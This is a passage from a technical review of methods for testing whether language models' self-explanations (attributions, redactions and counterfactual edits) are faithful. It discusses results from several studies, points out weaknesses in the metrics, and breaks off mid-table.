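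The larger Llama2 was also tested with several versions of the prompts. Some used [REMOVED] as the marker, and others asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text, because a model with some knowledge of itself might do better when asked about "you". None of these variations changed the results much.

### Different winners for different models

On the film reviews, the most faithful type of explanation was counterfactual edits for Llama2, attributions for Mistral and redaction explanations for Falcon 40B. Mistral was far better than any other model at listing the words that mattered for sentiment, although the larger Llama2 model is ten times its size.

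Faithfulness also depended on the task. Attributions from the larger Llama2 did well only on RTE and bAbI-1, and those from the smaller one did very poorly. Madsen and colleagues aren't surprised by the success on bAbI-1, where a person would need only a name and a place to answer the question. The larger Llama2 did nearly as well with redaction as with attribution, whereas Falcon 40B did much better with redaction on IMDB and MCTest. Larger models generally scored higher, with exceptions such as bAbI-1, where Falcon 40B's redactions were less faithful than Falcon 7B's.

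Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. Much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested in 2024, so the ranking of Llama2, Mistral and Falcon is mostly of historical interest. The check is still in use, and Doi and colleagues relied mainly on it to evaluate all three types of explanation.

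Later evidence on the general conclusion is mixed. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that their self-explanations largely matched human judgment but didn't fully follow the model's decision process. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often succeed in changing their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 newer models, including Gemini 3, but measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. A model could do well on that metric and still fail the redaction check.

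In one example from the appendix, a reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time". Llama2-70B classified the review as negative and listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words. It still answered "negative" with those two words redacted, so the explanation failed the test. But the redacted review still included complaints that an Australian story seemed to be set in America and that its hero had an Irish accent, and the model may have inferred what kind of word was missing from "the [REDACTED] film I have seen in a long time". The failure shows that the sentiment could be determined without these words, contrary to what the explanation implied, but they may still have been the two that mattered most.

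When asked to redact the same review, Llama2-70B hid "aKelly" (a misspelling in the original), "America" and "Irish", but left "awful" and "worst" in place. This explanation rightly failed the check too, because it missed the strongest criticism in the review. The earlier explanation failed even though it identified that criticism.

The prompt may explain the odd choice of words. People usually redact documents to protect names and places, and the model did roughly that here. Changing the marker to [REMOVED] wouldn't correct such a misunderstanding, because that version of the prompt still told the model to "redact" the important words. In the appendix, Llama2-70B hid the same three words with either marker. If this happened often, low redaction scores would partly measure how the model understood the instruction. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model understands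 the prompts.

### Passing by hiding too much

A model could pass the check every time by redacting the whole text. Madsen and colleagues say that such an explanation would be faithful but not very useful to people, and that they didn't see models do this in practice.

A total redaction would probably not be faithful. If an explanation is supposed to show what the answer depended on, then hiding every word of a review implies that "the" and "is" mattered as much as "awful", which is probably false. The model is prompted to redact the *most important* words, such that the text can't be classified without them. The check tests only whether the text can still be classified, so it can detect an explanation that leaves out something important but not one that includes something irrelevant.

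Milder cases did occur. One bAbI-1 text reads "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom." Llama2-70B listed "back" and "office" as the words that mattered for finding Mary. When the program hid both words, the model answered "unknown", so the explanation passed, though "back" can hardly have mattered. In an RTE example, the model had to decide whether Microsoft's Hotmail had raised its storage capacity to 250MB. It listed Microsoft, Hotmail, the storage capacity and the figure, but also Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which the paragraph mentions only as rivals. That explanation also passed.

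A model that lists more words will therefore tend to score higher, and some of the differences between models could reflect how much text each one hides. The pass rates would be easier to interpret alongside the average share of words hidden. A stronger control would hide the same number of randomly chosen words and measure how often the model answers "unknown". If it does so nearly as often as when the listed words are hidden, passing the test is little evidence that the explanation is faithful.

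### Consistency, faithfulness and the marker

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise the more basic objection that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. They are right about this check, which never looks inside the model. How damaging the objection is depends on how faithfulness is defined. If an explanation only has to report which parts of the input the answer depended on, changing the input is a reasonable way to test it. But a pass is still weak evidence if the model would have answered "unknown" for some other reason.

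The marker could be such a reason. Madsen and colleagues use [REDACTED] because deleting words would leave ungrammatical text, and the model might react strangely to that. To check that the marker itself caused no trouble, they compared the model's accuracy with and without the sentence in the prompt that mentions redacted words, and found little difference. But the model was classifying complete texts in that comparison, so the result suggests only that mentioning redaction does no harm. It doesn't show how the model reacts to a text that contains several markers.

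The similar scores for attribution and redaction on Llama2-70B don't show that the marker is harmless, because there is little reason to expect a harmful marker to affect the two types of explanation differently. Both end up as text with the same marker, which the model classifies using the same prompt. Both scores rise if markers make the model more likely to answer "unknown", and fall if the model ignores the markers and guesses the missing words.

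One RTE example in the appendix hints at the first effect. Llama2-70B's explanation for its "unknown" answer was partly that "several blank spaces" might have held important information. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but researchers could easily test for the effect by redacting only words that shouldn't matter, such as John's destination in the story about Mary, and counting how often the model stops answering.

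## Attribution and redaction scored on the same redacted inputs

If an attribution and a redaction explanation hide the same word in the same text, the self-consistency check tests the same input for both, so both must get the same verdict. Doi and colleagues built many such pairs as training data for more faithful self-explanations. They also scored attributions and redactions that the models wrote themselves, and these two types of explanation often got different verdicts.

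### Building both explanations from one word

The experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were judging whether a tweet is positive or negative (the Sentiment140 dataset), deciding whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and assigning a news headline to one of four topics (AGNews).

For each input, Doi and colleagues replaced one word at a time with [REDACTED] and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

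I(w) = p(x) − p(x with w replaced by [REDACTED])

w* = the word with the largest I(w)

I(w) is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale, and w* is the word that maximises it. w* was then presented as an attribution, a redaction and a counterfactual. If w* is "hate", the attribution lists it and the redaction hides it. For the counterfactual, Tulu-2 was given the redacted sentence and asked for one word that would make its second most likely answer very likely, such as "love".

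To see whether these explanations were better than those the models write without such a search, they scored both sets on 1,000 tweets with a version of Madsen and colleagues' check. An explanation passes if the model's answer changes.

| Model | Who chose the word | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | Search for w* | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.331 |
| Tulu-2 7B | The model | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.186 |
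| Tulu-2 13B | Search for w* | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.435 |
| Tulu-2 13B | The model | 0.134 | 0.090 | 0.335 |

### Why the constructed scores are identical

Doi and colleagues expected the constructed attributions and redactions to tie because, as they explain in a footnote, both are evaluated on the same redacted inputs. To score the attribution, a program hides the word "hate", which is already hidden in the redaction. The model therefore reads the same text with the same prompt in both cases, and with the randomness turned off it gives the same answer.

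The two scores therefore had to match, and would have matched even if w* had been a random word, although both would probably have been lower. The match is a useful check on the pipeline, because a mismatch would have pointed to a bug, such as a program failing to find a word because of a capital letter. But it isn't independent confirmation that the explanations are faithful, because both columns report the same measurement.

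In the film review, likewise, explanation A passes and explanation B fails whether each is written as an attribution or as a redaction. A counterfactual's result can differ from the other two because it replaces the removed word with a new one. If the search selected "but" and the model generated "and" as the replacement, the probability would be 0.70 and the counterfactual would fail, even though the attribution and redaction built from "but" pass.

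The 7B model's own attributions and redactions also both score 0.124, but these scores could have differed because the model wrote the two separately. On a larger set of about 5,000 tweets, they scored 0.120 and 0.102. So equal scores don't show whether two explanations hid the same words, and checking that requires comparing the redacted inputs.

### A word chosen by the operation that scores it

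The search for w* hides each word in turn and picks the one that causes the largest drop in probability. The check then hides w* and tests whether the answer changes, so it would be surprising if words chosen this way did badly compared with the words the model chose itself.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, state as a general theorem that scoring each word by the effect of removing it alone gives the best possible result on the top-word flip metric. They ask why anyone who accepts that metric would use another explanation method. For a task with two labels, the reason is that if hiding the word with the largest effect doesn't push the probability of the original answer below 0.50, hiding any other single word won't either.

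(With three labels the theorem needs some care. Hiding one word might lower the original answer to 0.40 and leave the other two at 0.30 each, so the answer stays the same. Hiding another word might lower it only to 0.45 but raise a rival to 0.50, which changes the answer.)

This means 0.342 is roughly the maximum for one-word attributions on those 1,000 tweets with the 7B model, assuming the model puts nearly all its probability on the two labels. For the other 65.8% of the tweets, redacting one word never changes the answer. For the 13B model the figure is 69.6%. Even the best one-word explanations mostly fail, and training the model to explain itself better can't fix that unless it also changes how the model classifies tweets.

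Redundancy is one likely reason, as with "wonderful" and "superb" in the film review. Zhou and Shah make the same point about "This movie is great, superb and beautiful".

The models' own scores also look better when compared with the maximum. A pass rate of 0.124 is over a third of what was achievable, and the 13B model's attributions reached 44% of their maximum. These results are still poor, but less so than they would be if a perfect explainer could score 1.

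The best single word needn't belong to the best group of words. On sentences from film reviews, Zhou and Shah found that ranking words by the effect of removing each one alone gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.509. LIME reached 0.682, and a search for the ranking with the best combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency reached 0.740. So w* is a good target for one-word explanations but a more doubtful starting point for longer ones.

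### Where the models' own explanations come apart

When the models choose their own words, either the attribution score or the redaction score can be higher. The table gives the one-word results before any training, with the number of explanations that counted towards each score in brackets. Each test set had about 5,000 items.

| Model and task | Attribution | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 0.120 (4,600) | 0.102 (886) |
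| 7B, inference | 0.199 (4,925) | 0.244 (1,330) |
| 7B, headlines | 0.248 (4,528) | 0.237 (1,743) |
| 13B, tweets | 0.140 (4,618) | 0.110 (1,291) |
| 13B, inference | 0.177 (4,865) | 0.317 (685) |
| 13B, headlines | 0.185 (4,204) | 0.149 (2,743) |

For both models, attribution did better on tweets and headlines, and redaction did better on inference. When the models could hide any number of words in a tweet, attribution scored 0.216 against redaction's 0.074 for the 7B model, and 0.234 against 0.125 for the 13B model.

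**Excluded items.** Doi and colleagues dropped every explanation that broke the format. An attribution had to list one word from the input, and a redaction had to hide one word and copy the rest exactly. They argue that a model's failure to follow these instructions isn't evidence that its explanation is unfaithful. That seems fair, but it means the two scores cover very different sets of items. On the inference task, the 13B model's attribution score covers 97% of the items and its redaction score covers 14%.

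A pass rate of 0.317 on 685 redactions is about 217 passes, and 0.177 on 4,865 attributions is about 861. If excluded explanations counted as failures, attribution would have the higher pass rate, 17% to redaction's 4%. It is also unclear which would do better on the sentences that the model redacted properly, because the 861 successful attributions could include most of those sentences or none of them. Perhaps short sentences are easier to copy exactly and a single word matters more in them, in which case the exclusions would raise redaction's pass rate. Scoring both explanations only on items where the model followed the rules for both would remove this problem.

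Under the one-word rule, if both explanations for a shared item hide the same word and it occurs only once, the redacted inputs are identical and the verdicts must match. Any remaining gap has to come from items where the model listed one word and hid another. Sorting the shared items by whether the two words match would show how often they differ and whether the listed word or the hidden word tends to be the better choice.

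The models may well choose different words for attribution and redaction. Llama2-70B listed "awful" and "worst" for the Ned Kelly review but redacted names and places. In the Tulu-2 experiments, the prompts may have encouraged such differences. For tweets, the attribution prompt specifies the most important word "such that without this word the sentiment cannot be determined", and the redaction prompt has no such condition. For inference, the redaction prompt repeats the sentence whose truth is in question, while the attribution prompt refers only to "the implication". In both cases, the style with the more informative prompt scored higher. For headlines, where the two prompts give nearly the same instruction, the gaps are smaller than on inference. This evidence is only suggestive, but rerunning the experiment with matching instructions would be easy.

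The mismatch is worse when the model can choose several words. The attribution prompt asks for the words that determine the sentiment, while the redaction prompt asks the model to replace "the most important words in the text" and doesn't mention sentiment. The model may infer that sentiment is meant, because it has just answered a question about it in the same conversation, but it could also reasonably hide the topic of the tweet. This mismatch might explain part of the gap between 0.216 and 0.074. It might also explain why the 7B model's redactions did worse when it could choose any number of words (0.074) than when it chose one (0.102), since hiding more text should generally make the answer easier to change.

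If a model lists five words in its attribution but hides only two in its redaction, the attribution has an advantage. Doi and colleagues therefore allow exactly one word in most of their experiments. Where they allow more, they also report pass rates separately for explanations of one to five words. This helps, but tweets for which the model lists five words probably differ in kind from those for which it lists one. A stricter comparison would cut the longer explanation of each tweet to the length of the shorter one and run the check again. Since the prompt doesn't ask the model to rank the words, the experimenter would have to decide which ones to drop, perhaps by trying several random cuts.

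When a word is repeated, an attribution can remove more of the input than a redaction, even though both explanations name the same word. In the invented tweet "not good, not even close", if the model lists "not" and a program replaces every match, both copies disappear, while a redaction that follows the one-word rule hides only one. Tweets in the dataset average 13 words, so this can't affect many of them, but "not" is the kind of word that matters for sentiment and gets repeated. Restricting the comparison to words that occur once would avoid this mismatch, as would having the program hide only the copy that the model redacted.

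**Different pass rules** can't explain the gaps in the table, because Doi and colleagues apply the same rule to both styles. But the different rules make it hard to compare these results with the similar attribution and redaction scores that Madsen and colleagues found for Llama2-70B. Llama2-70B could answer "unknown", while Tulu-2 had to call every tweet positive or negative, so a redaction that left no basis for choosing might still fail if Tulu-2 repeated its original label. On the inference task, "maybe" was available for uncertain cases and counted as a change if Tulu-2's original answer was yes or no. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the model, someone could classify the same redacted inputs twice, once with "unknown" as an option and once without.

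### Training on the constructed explanations

Doi and colleagues trained each model on about 50,000 constructed explanations of one style for one task, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to preserve its other skills. Scores for the style and task each model was trained on rose in 15 of 18 cases. The 13B model's scores on tweets rose from 0.140 to 0.255 for attribution, from 0.110 to 0.204 for redaction and from 0.303 to 0.595 for counterfactuals.

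As a control, other copies of the model were trained on the correct labels instead of explanations. These copies became much better at the tasks, but their faithfulness scores often rose by less than 0.01 or fell. So better task performance alone doesn't explain the faithfulness gains from training on explanations.

Two of the three exceptions look like artefacts of the exclusions. The 13B model's redaction score on the inference task fell from 0.317 to 0.306, but the first figure covers 685 explanations and the second covers 4,983, so the number of passes rose from about 217 to about 1,525. Its counterfactual score on the same task fell from 0.243 to 0.192, while the number of explanations kept rose from 536 to 4,874. Training taught the models to follow the format, so the "before" scores describe a small and probably unusual part of the data.

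The third exception is harder to dismiss. The score for the 7B model's attributions on headlines fell from 0.248 to 0.199, with more than 4,500 explanations kept both times. Its accuracy on headlines also fell, from 75.0% to 53.2%. Doi and colleagues say that training caused no significant drop in accuracy, but this looks like one, and the 13B model's accuracy fell by a similar amount (from 81.5% to 59.7%) after the same kind of training. In these cases, the scores before and after training come from classifiers that behave quite differently.

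Training also raised scores on multi-word attributions, although the models had been trained only on single words. On tweets, the 7B model's score rose from 0.216 to 0.451 and the 13B model's from 0.234 to 0.435. The gains from attribution training also carried over to new tasks. The 13B model trained on tweets gained 0.072 on inference and 0.044 on headlines. Models trained on redactions or counterfactuals had trouble with tasks they hadn't been trained on.

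### Transfer from one style to another

Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model on one type of explanation and testing it on the others. If the others improved too, that would be evidence that the model had a general ability to explain itself, which might extend to free-form explanations that nobody can check directly. Doi and colleagues ran this test on the 13B model and report consistent improvements across explanation styles. For example, a model trained only to name the important word in a tweet also produced more faithful redactions and counterfactuals than the model without this training.

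Some of these results rest on very little data. Each of the three tasks has six combinations of a training style and a different test style. Of these 18 combinations, four are scored on fewer than 50 explanations, including two scored on only one. The redaction result in the example above is also weakly supported, because only 175 of the model's 5,000 redactions met the format rules after attribution training on tweets, down from 1,291 before training. The attribution scores have more data behind them, since models trained on redactions or counterfactuals still produced between 3,293 and 4,793 usable attributions per task.

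The attribution and redaction styles are also more alike than they look. For each input, their training sets contain the same word w*, and the same redacted text determines whether either explanation passes. A model that learns to name "hate" and then hides "hate" when asked for a redaction has learned one answer that it can give in two formats. That ability is useful, because the untrained models often lacked it, but checking for it is not the out-of-domain test that Madsen and colleagues had in mind.

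Counterfactuals should be a better test when the model has to find a new word, but the prompt also allows it to delete one. Doi and colleagues report that deletion is the most frequent edit in the attribution-trained model's successful counterfactuals for tweets, ahead of "happy", "hate" and "good". Deleting the word that the model has learned to name is close to redacting it. Separate scores for deletions and replacements would show how much of the improvement involves choosing a suitable new word.

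### Whether the models learned more than the test

Doi and colleagues consider whether training only taught the models heuristics suited to the evaluation. They answer that the models' vocabulary changes with the situation. The attribution-trained model names words like "not", "can't" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines, which it was never trained to explain. In counterfactuals for tweets, it uses emotional words rather than the negations common in its attributions.

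This rules out a fixed list of words, but a model could produce the same pattern by always picking the word most typical of its answer, such as "hate" for a negative tweet or "Iraq" for world news. Anyone who speaks English could do that without knowing anything about Tulu-2. The lists also include only explanations that passed, so they don't show whether the failures used different words.

Another possibility is that training changed how the model responds to redacted text. The same model writes the explanation and answers the redacted inputs, so its score could rise because hiding *any* word now changes its answer more often. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a related way to inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by manipulating a model's confidence while its predictions and explanations stay the same. Zhou and Shah are more optimistic about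 optimising for a metric, because explanations they searched for using those two metrics also did well on others on average. But they changed only the explanations, not the model. Hiding a random word in each tweet before and after training would show whether redaction in general had become more likely to change Tulu-2's answers.

It would also help to make the evaluation test differ more from the training test. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word if and only if it had changed their answer. They measured the correlation between influence and mention, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After training on random word insertions, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.536 on the same kind of insertion but 0.178 on hints about what the user believed. Training on hints didn't help with random words,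 and the other model they tested, Qwen3-8B, showed no such transfer in either direction. Training can therefore carry over to another type of test, but this study found much less transfer than the results across Tulu-2's styles might suggest. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had more success when they trained models to predict the effects of specific changes to a prompt, and this skill carried over to new settings. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

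If Tulu-2 has learned something about itself, it should also have an advantage over another model trained on the same explanations. Studies that make this comparison on related tasks have had mixed results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained two models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also found a large advantage for a model judging its own behavior. Karvonen's team also used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but with more varied prompts, and found no advantage. It isn't clear why the results differ.

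A third test relies on the fact that training changes a model's behaviour while the training explanations stay fixed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original version's behaviour, then examined cases where the trained and original versions behaved differently. The trained model described its own current behaviour in 79% of these cases on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. A model that had only memorised the training explanations would have described the original's behaviour. The explanations fitted the trained model better only when training also penalised changes in its ordinary answers. Without the penalty, they fitted the original better.

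The same test would work on Tulu-2. After training, someone could search for w* again and pick out the tweets where it has changed. If the model names the new word, it is tracking its own behaviour, and if it names the old one, it is repeating what it was taught. The large drop in accuracy on headlines suggests that headlines would provide many such cases, and that training lacked the stability Qwen3-8B seems to have needed.

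## Testing explanations with counterfactual edits

Redaction only removes evidence, but a counterfactual edit also adds some by replacing the old word with a new one. If the answer flips, either the removal or the addition could be the cause. In the film review, changing "wonderful" to "awful" turns the answer negative, while changing "but" to "and" doesn't. The edits therefore support explanation B, which names "wonderful", whereas redaction supported explanation A, which names "but".

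The redacted versions of the review make it possible to split each drop into two parts:

p(x) − p(edited) = [p(x) − p(redacted)] + [p(redacted) − p(edited)]

| Edit | Total drop | From hiding the old word | From adding the new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" to "awful" | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| "but" to "and" | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Most of the first drop comes from "awful". Hiding "wonderful" has little effect on the model's output, but putting criticism in its place has a large one. In the second edit, "and" restores 0.40 of the 0.60 lost by hiding "but". If the marker itself causes part of that 0.60, the last column contains the same amount with the opposite sign. The total drop is unaffected because neither the original nor the edited review contains a marker.

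The result also depends on the replacement word. "And" is a mild replacement for "but". The model might well classify "Slow, never wonderful and superb" as negative, so A would pass too. Changing "wonderful" to "good" probably wouldn't flip the prediction, so B would fail. A failed edit therefore shows only that this replacement wasn't enough, and a successful one doesn't show that the model relied much on the old word. One control is to add "awful" and leave "wonderful" in place. If the model also classifies "Slow, but awful, wonderful and superb" as negative, the original flip is little evidence that it relied on "wonderful".

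### Edits that models write themselves

When a model offers an edit as its explanation, the edit is *valid* if it reverses the answer. The flip rate is the share of edits that are valid.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* covers ten open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another (the e-SNLI dataset). It then edited each text as little as possible to reverse its own answer, and classified the edited text. The researchers also measured how many of the edits fell inside passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. The table gives averages over three prompts for the smallest and largest model in each family.

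| Task and family | Flip rate, smallest to largest | Edits inside human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 0.042 to 0.893 | 0.334 to 0.500 |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 0.124 to 0.873 | 0.298 to 0.585 |
| Inference, Llama | 0.198 to 0.885 | 0.257 to 0.505 |
| Inference, Qwen | 0.514 to 0.936 | 0.341 to 0.498 |

The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. This strong trend could reflect better writing as much as better self-knowledge. With the basic prompt, the 1-billion-parameter Llama changed about half the text of the film reviews, by edit distance, but flipped only 3% of its answers. It may have produced poor edits, or it may give the same answer to nearly everything. Having each model classify edits written by a different model would help separate writing skill from self-knowledge. If Qwen's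 edits flip Llama's answers as often as Llama's own edits do, the skill involved is knowing what a negative review looks like.

Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the evidence humans marked (a correlation of 0.78). The researchers conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. However, overlap with human marks measures plausibility, so a large model that relied on unusual evidence and edited exactly that evidence would score badly despite identifying it correctly.

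One of the three prompts combines attribution with editing. The model first lists the words that caused its answer, then edits the text by changing only those words. According to the paper, this made the edits more minimal and closer to the human evidence but less faithful. The flip rates are more mixed, rising in 11 of 20 settings and falling in 9 compared with the basic prompt. Six of the nine falls came from the three largest Qwen models, which did worse on both tasks when limited to the words they had listed. Their lists may have left out words that mattered, or with the basic prompt these models may have been flipping answers by changing other parts of the text. The prompt that kept the model's first answer in the conversation did best overall, with the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 settings.

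### Valid edits and minimal edits

The paper illustrates its method with the sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", which the model turns into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Only four of the original words remain. Almost any sentiment model would call the new sentence positive, so the flip doesn't show whether "dull", "predictable" or "failed" mattered most. A model can get a perfect flip rate by ignoring the input and writing a clear example of the other class. Flips are much harder to get with small edits. When Doi and colleagues allowed only one word to change, even their constructed counterfactuals scored 0.331 and 0.435.

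This is why researchers also want edits to be *minimal*, meaning no larger than the flip requires. The ten-model study measured how close each edited text was to the original, and its researchers describe the edits as localised. For the largest Qwen model with the basic prompt, the edit distance on film reviews was still 22% of the length of the longer text. Whether 22% is too much depends on the smallest edit that would have worked, which is very hard to find because ordinary language allows so many edits.

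Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got round this by using small tables of data. In one task, a model read a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicted whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The other two tasks were predicting a person's income and whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every allowed combination of values, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could ask a model about all of them and look up the nearest input with the opposite answer. They then calculated

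excess distance = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest input that flips the answer)

where d runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the dataset.

When Mayne and colleagues asked only for a counterfactual, the edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to make a cheap house expensive, 46% of its edits were the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That edit is valid but nearly useless for locating o3's decision boundary.

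Asking explicitly for the smallest possible edit produced the opposite problem, with most edits failing to flip the answer. Across seven models, average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that did work were now very close to minimal, with an excess distance of 0.02 or less for o3. On average, the models found the smallest edit that flips the answer only 15% of the time.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four options in a separate test. Unstable answers don't explain it either. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. A better clue is that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own answer in 30 reasoning traces, and often discussed the decision boundary of some external model instead. But telling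 it to predict its own answers only raised validity from 21.4% to 23.3%. Newer models may well do better than these seven.

The ten-model study also asked for minimal edits and got flip rates above 0.9 from its largest models. These findings are compatible if those models made larger edits than necessary, as o3 did with the looser prompt. This could have gone unnoticed because there was no known smallest edit to a film review to compare against. It may also be easier for a model to reverse a review by swapping praise for criticism than to guess the exact age at which its own prediction changes. *Mind the Gap* tested counterfactuals on three classification tasks and found that they didn't always change the model's prediction.

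### Using edits to grade an attribution

Researchers can also use edits to test another kind of explanation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, wanted to grade attributions without showing the model gaps or markers, which look nothing like the text that a next-word predictor learns from. They used one language model as the predictor, whose answers need explaining, and another as an editor. The test has five steps:

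1. The predictor classifies a text. Its second most likely label becomes the rival label.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the answer over the rival.
3. A program masks the top 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to suit the rival label.
4. The predictor classifies the new text. If the answer hasn't flipped, the program goes back to the original and masks the top 20%, then 30%, up to 50%.
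5. The attribution's score is the share masked when the answer flipped, or 50% if it never did. Lower is better.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the editor by hiding between 5% and 50% of the tokens in ordinary labelled texts and having it restore them from the remaining text and the correct label. The editor learned which words go with which label, so when it is given the wrong label, it writes words that match that label.

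The predictor was Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, used in two versions: one fine-tuned for each task and one with general instruction tuning. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned version with Pythia-1.4B as the editor, on 200 texts per dataset. The figure in brackets is the percentage of texts for which the prediction flipped.

| Attribution method | Film sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AG-News) |
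|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 (67.5) | 29.1 (78.5) | 42.9 (22.0) |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 33.4 (66.5) | 31.0 (75.5) | 42.6 (22.0) |
| Word omission | 35.5 (56.5) | 32.7 (59.0) | 42.0 (24.5) |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 (32.0) | 36.1 (54.5) | 43.1 (21.5) |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 (22.0) | 44.0 (30.5) | 44.0 (18.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 (18.5) | 43.3 (33.5) | 43.8 (16.5) |
| Random order | 44.6 (22.5) | 43.8 (33.5) | 44.0 (18.5) |

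On the film datasets, gradient norms came first with all three editors. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients did about as well as chance. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and the five steps used may have been too few. On news, no method did much better than chance.

Because failures count as 50%, the scores mix how often an attribution led to a flip with how much masking the flip took. We can calculate that successful flips on film sentences took about 26% masking on average, both with gradient norms (L1) and with a random order. So the gap between their scores, 33.5 and 44.6, comes almost entirely from how many sentences flipped. The gap is still meaningful, since the sentences that flip under random masking are presumably the easy ones, but "percentage of tokens needed" is a slightly misleading description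 of the score.

Gradient norms may do well on counterfactual edits partly because they measure sensitivity to change, which an editor trying to flip the prediction can exploit. Word omission measures how much the prediction depends on the existing word, and gradient × input roughly estimates the same thing. In the invented review, replacing "wonderful" could change the prediction a lot, although the prediction hardly depends on that word. If this is common in real sentences, an attribution method could rank first on edits and lower on redaction without either measurement being wrong.

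### Whether the edited text looks normal to the model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested whether altered texts were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the predictor was trained on, by measuring the probability the predictor assigned to them. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences.

When masks replaced the words chosen by gradient norm (L1), 94.8% of film sentences were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma, compared with 1.4% when the Pythia-1.4B editor replaced them. For the fine-tuned Gemma, the figures were 0.0% with masks and 1.1% with the editor. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the zero as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate corrupted input. Fine-tuning may instead have made the detector unreliable. By definition, about 1% of the original sentences exceed the threshold, and it would be odd if masking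 up to half their words made sentences more normal. A model trained only to output labels may no longer give useful probabilities for the text itself.

They also compared the three editors with four ways of removing words or hiding them from the model, to see whether all seven rank the attribution methods in the same order. For the fine-tuned Gemma, the seven rankings correlated highly. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the editors' rankings still agreed well with each other, but the correlations for the other four methods were low.

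This is decent evidence that rankings based on masks are unreliable for general-purpose models. It is weaker evidence that the editors' rankings are right, because all three editors learned the same task in the same way and may share biases. Many texts also never flipped. When no attribution leads to a flip, all the attributions score 50%, so they can't be ranked.

### How much of a flip is the editor's doing

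The random order in the table gives an estimate of the editor's share of the flips. On film sentences, the editor flipped 22.5% of the answers with random words masked, a third of the 67.5% it flipped with the best attribution. On news the figures were 18.5% and 24.5%, so the choice of words made much less difference. The editor's share was higher still when GPT-J, the largest editor, rewrote film reviews for the instruction-tuned Gemma. Random masking flipped 55.5% of the answers, while masking the words with the largest gradients flipped only 44.0%.

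A raw score is therefore not very informative until one subtracts the score the same editor gets with random words. Even then, the editor might be exploiting shortcuts in the predictor, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. For example, if one particular word always made Gemma answer "negative", an editor could flip the answer wherever it had room to write that word, and the attribution would score well just for making room. A useful control would be to fill the same gaps twice, once towards the rival label and once towards the original one. If the answer flips only with the rival label, the new words caused the flip, but if it flips both times, the model probably needed the old words.

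### Do a model's attributions and edits agree?

In their study of record matching, Teofili and colleagues measured how well three models' attributions agreed with their edits, across ten datasets, in two ways:

attribution share = total score of the changed features / total score of all features

top-k overlap = number of changed features among the k highest-scored / number of changed features

A feature is either a whole field, such as a product's price, or a single word. The table gives the range of averages across models and prompts. CERTA is a post-hoc method that copies values from other records until the answer flips.

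| Measure | Self-explanations, fields | Self-explanations, words | CERTA, fields | CERTA, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | 0.06–0.78 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.14–0.29 |
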